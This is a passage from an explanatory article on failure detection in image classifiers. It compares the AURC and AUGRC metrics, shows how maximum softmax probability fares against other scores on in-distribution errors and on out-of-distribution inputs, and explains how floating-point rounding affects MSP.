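| C | right, new, right, wrong, right | 25% | 50% | 34.7% | 24.0% |

For score B, accepting inputs one at a time gives selective risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, with a mean of 19.7%. The generalised risks are 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, with a mean of 16%. Score A is a perfect OOD detector, but it is much worse than B at keeping out mistakes because it gives its highest value to an input the classifier mislabels.

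Scores A and C have the same AUGRC and rank right answers above failures equally well, but A has a much worse AURC. A failure in first place makes the selective risk 100% at the lowest coverage and keeps it high for several steps. Traub and colleagues consider this a fault. On CIFAR-10, a few top-ranked images made AURC favour the worse of two methods, although the other method had 446 failures in total. Most of these images were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC can depend heavily on errors in the test data. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of six datasets.

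On a large test set, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC for failures:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC for failures) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

This is the chance that the first of two random inputs is a failure and has the higher score. It improves whenever the classifier becomes more accurate or the score ranks failures better. An operator who has chosen a threshold may still prefer selective risk, the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong.

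Measures that include accuracy can reverse a comparison. *A Call to Reflect* compared MC dropout with ConfidNet, which trains an extra output to estimate whether the predicted label is right. ConfidNet was better at ranking its own network's errors, but dropout made the network more accurate. On CIFAR-100, dropout had the better AURC, which reflects both ranking and accuracy, at 6.7% against 7.3% (lower is better).

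### The winner under each aim

*A Call to Reflect* tested scores from several fields on ordinary test images, altered images and new classes. None of the methods it took from the literature beat MSP across the whole range. These are the AURCs for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet:

| Test for CIFAR-100 classifiers | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
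| Unseen kinds of a known class | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Noise, blur and similar damage | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

MSP is best in the first three rows, where the failures are wrong labels for known classes. In the last two rows, which leave out misclassified ID images, another score is slightly better. AURC is higher in those two rows partly because so many of the inputs are failures by design. If half the inputs come from new classes, even a perfect score has an AURC of about 15%, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

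Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores and also found that simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at detecting errors on known classes, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Other kinds of score were best at detecting OOD images. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, note that complex OOD detectors do about as well as MSP or worse at detecting failures. On medical images, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat MSP, whereas MSP was barely above chance on *OpenMIBOOD*'s near-OOD images. Those two benchmarks use different images and networks, but the change of aim from detecting errors to detecting OOD images probably explains much of the contrast.

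Papers that use MSP as a baseline on very confident networks may have understated its performance, because computers round its highest values. In the usual 32-bit format, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 becomes exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the logits differ by more than about 17, so inputs with gaps of 18 and 25 receive the same score. *A Call to Reflect* found that rounding affected 82% of CIFAR-10 test images on its transformer. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting failures from 85.9% to 94.9%.

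The change of aim answers part of Li and colleagues' objection. Uncertainty about which label applies is a good reason to expect a wrong label, and rejecting an ambiguous photograph may be useful even if it is in-distribution. But when the car-and-truck network confidently labels a dog, it makes an error under either aim, and MSP misses it.

Failure detection also doesn't suit every user. A biologist who wants to find new species needs to separate them from known species that are hard for the classifier to identify. MSP gives low values to both, and in the label-noise study it did no better than chance at separating misclassified known images from unknown ones.
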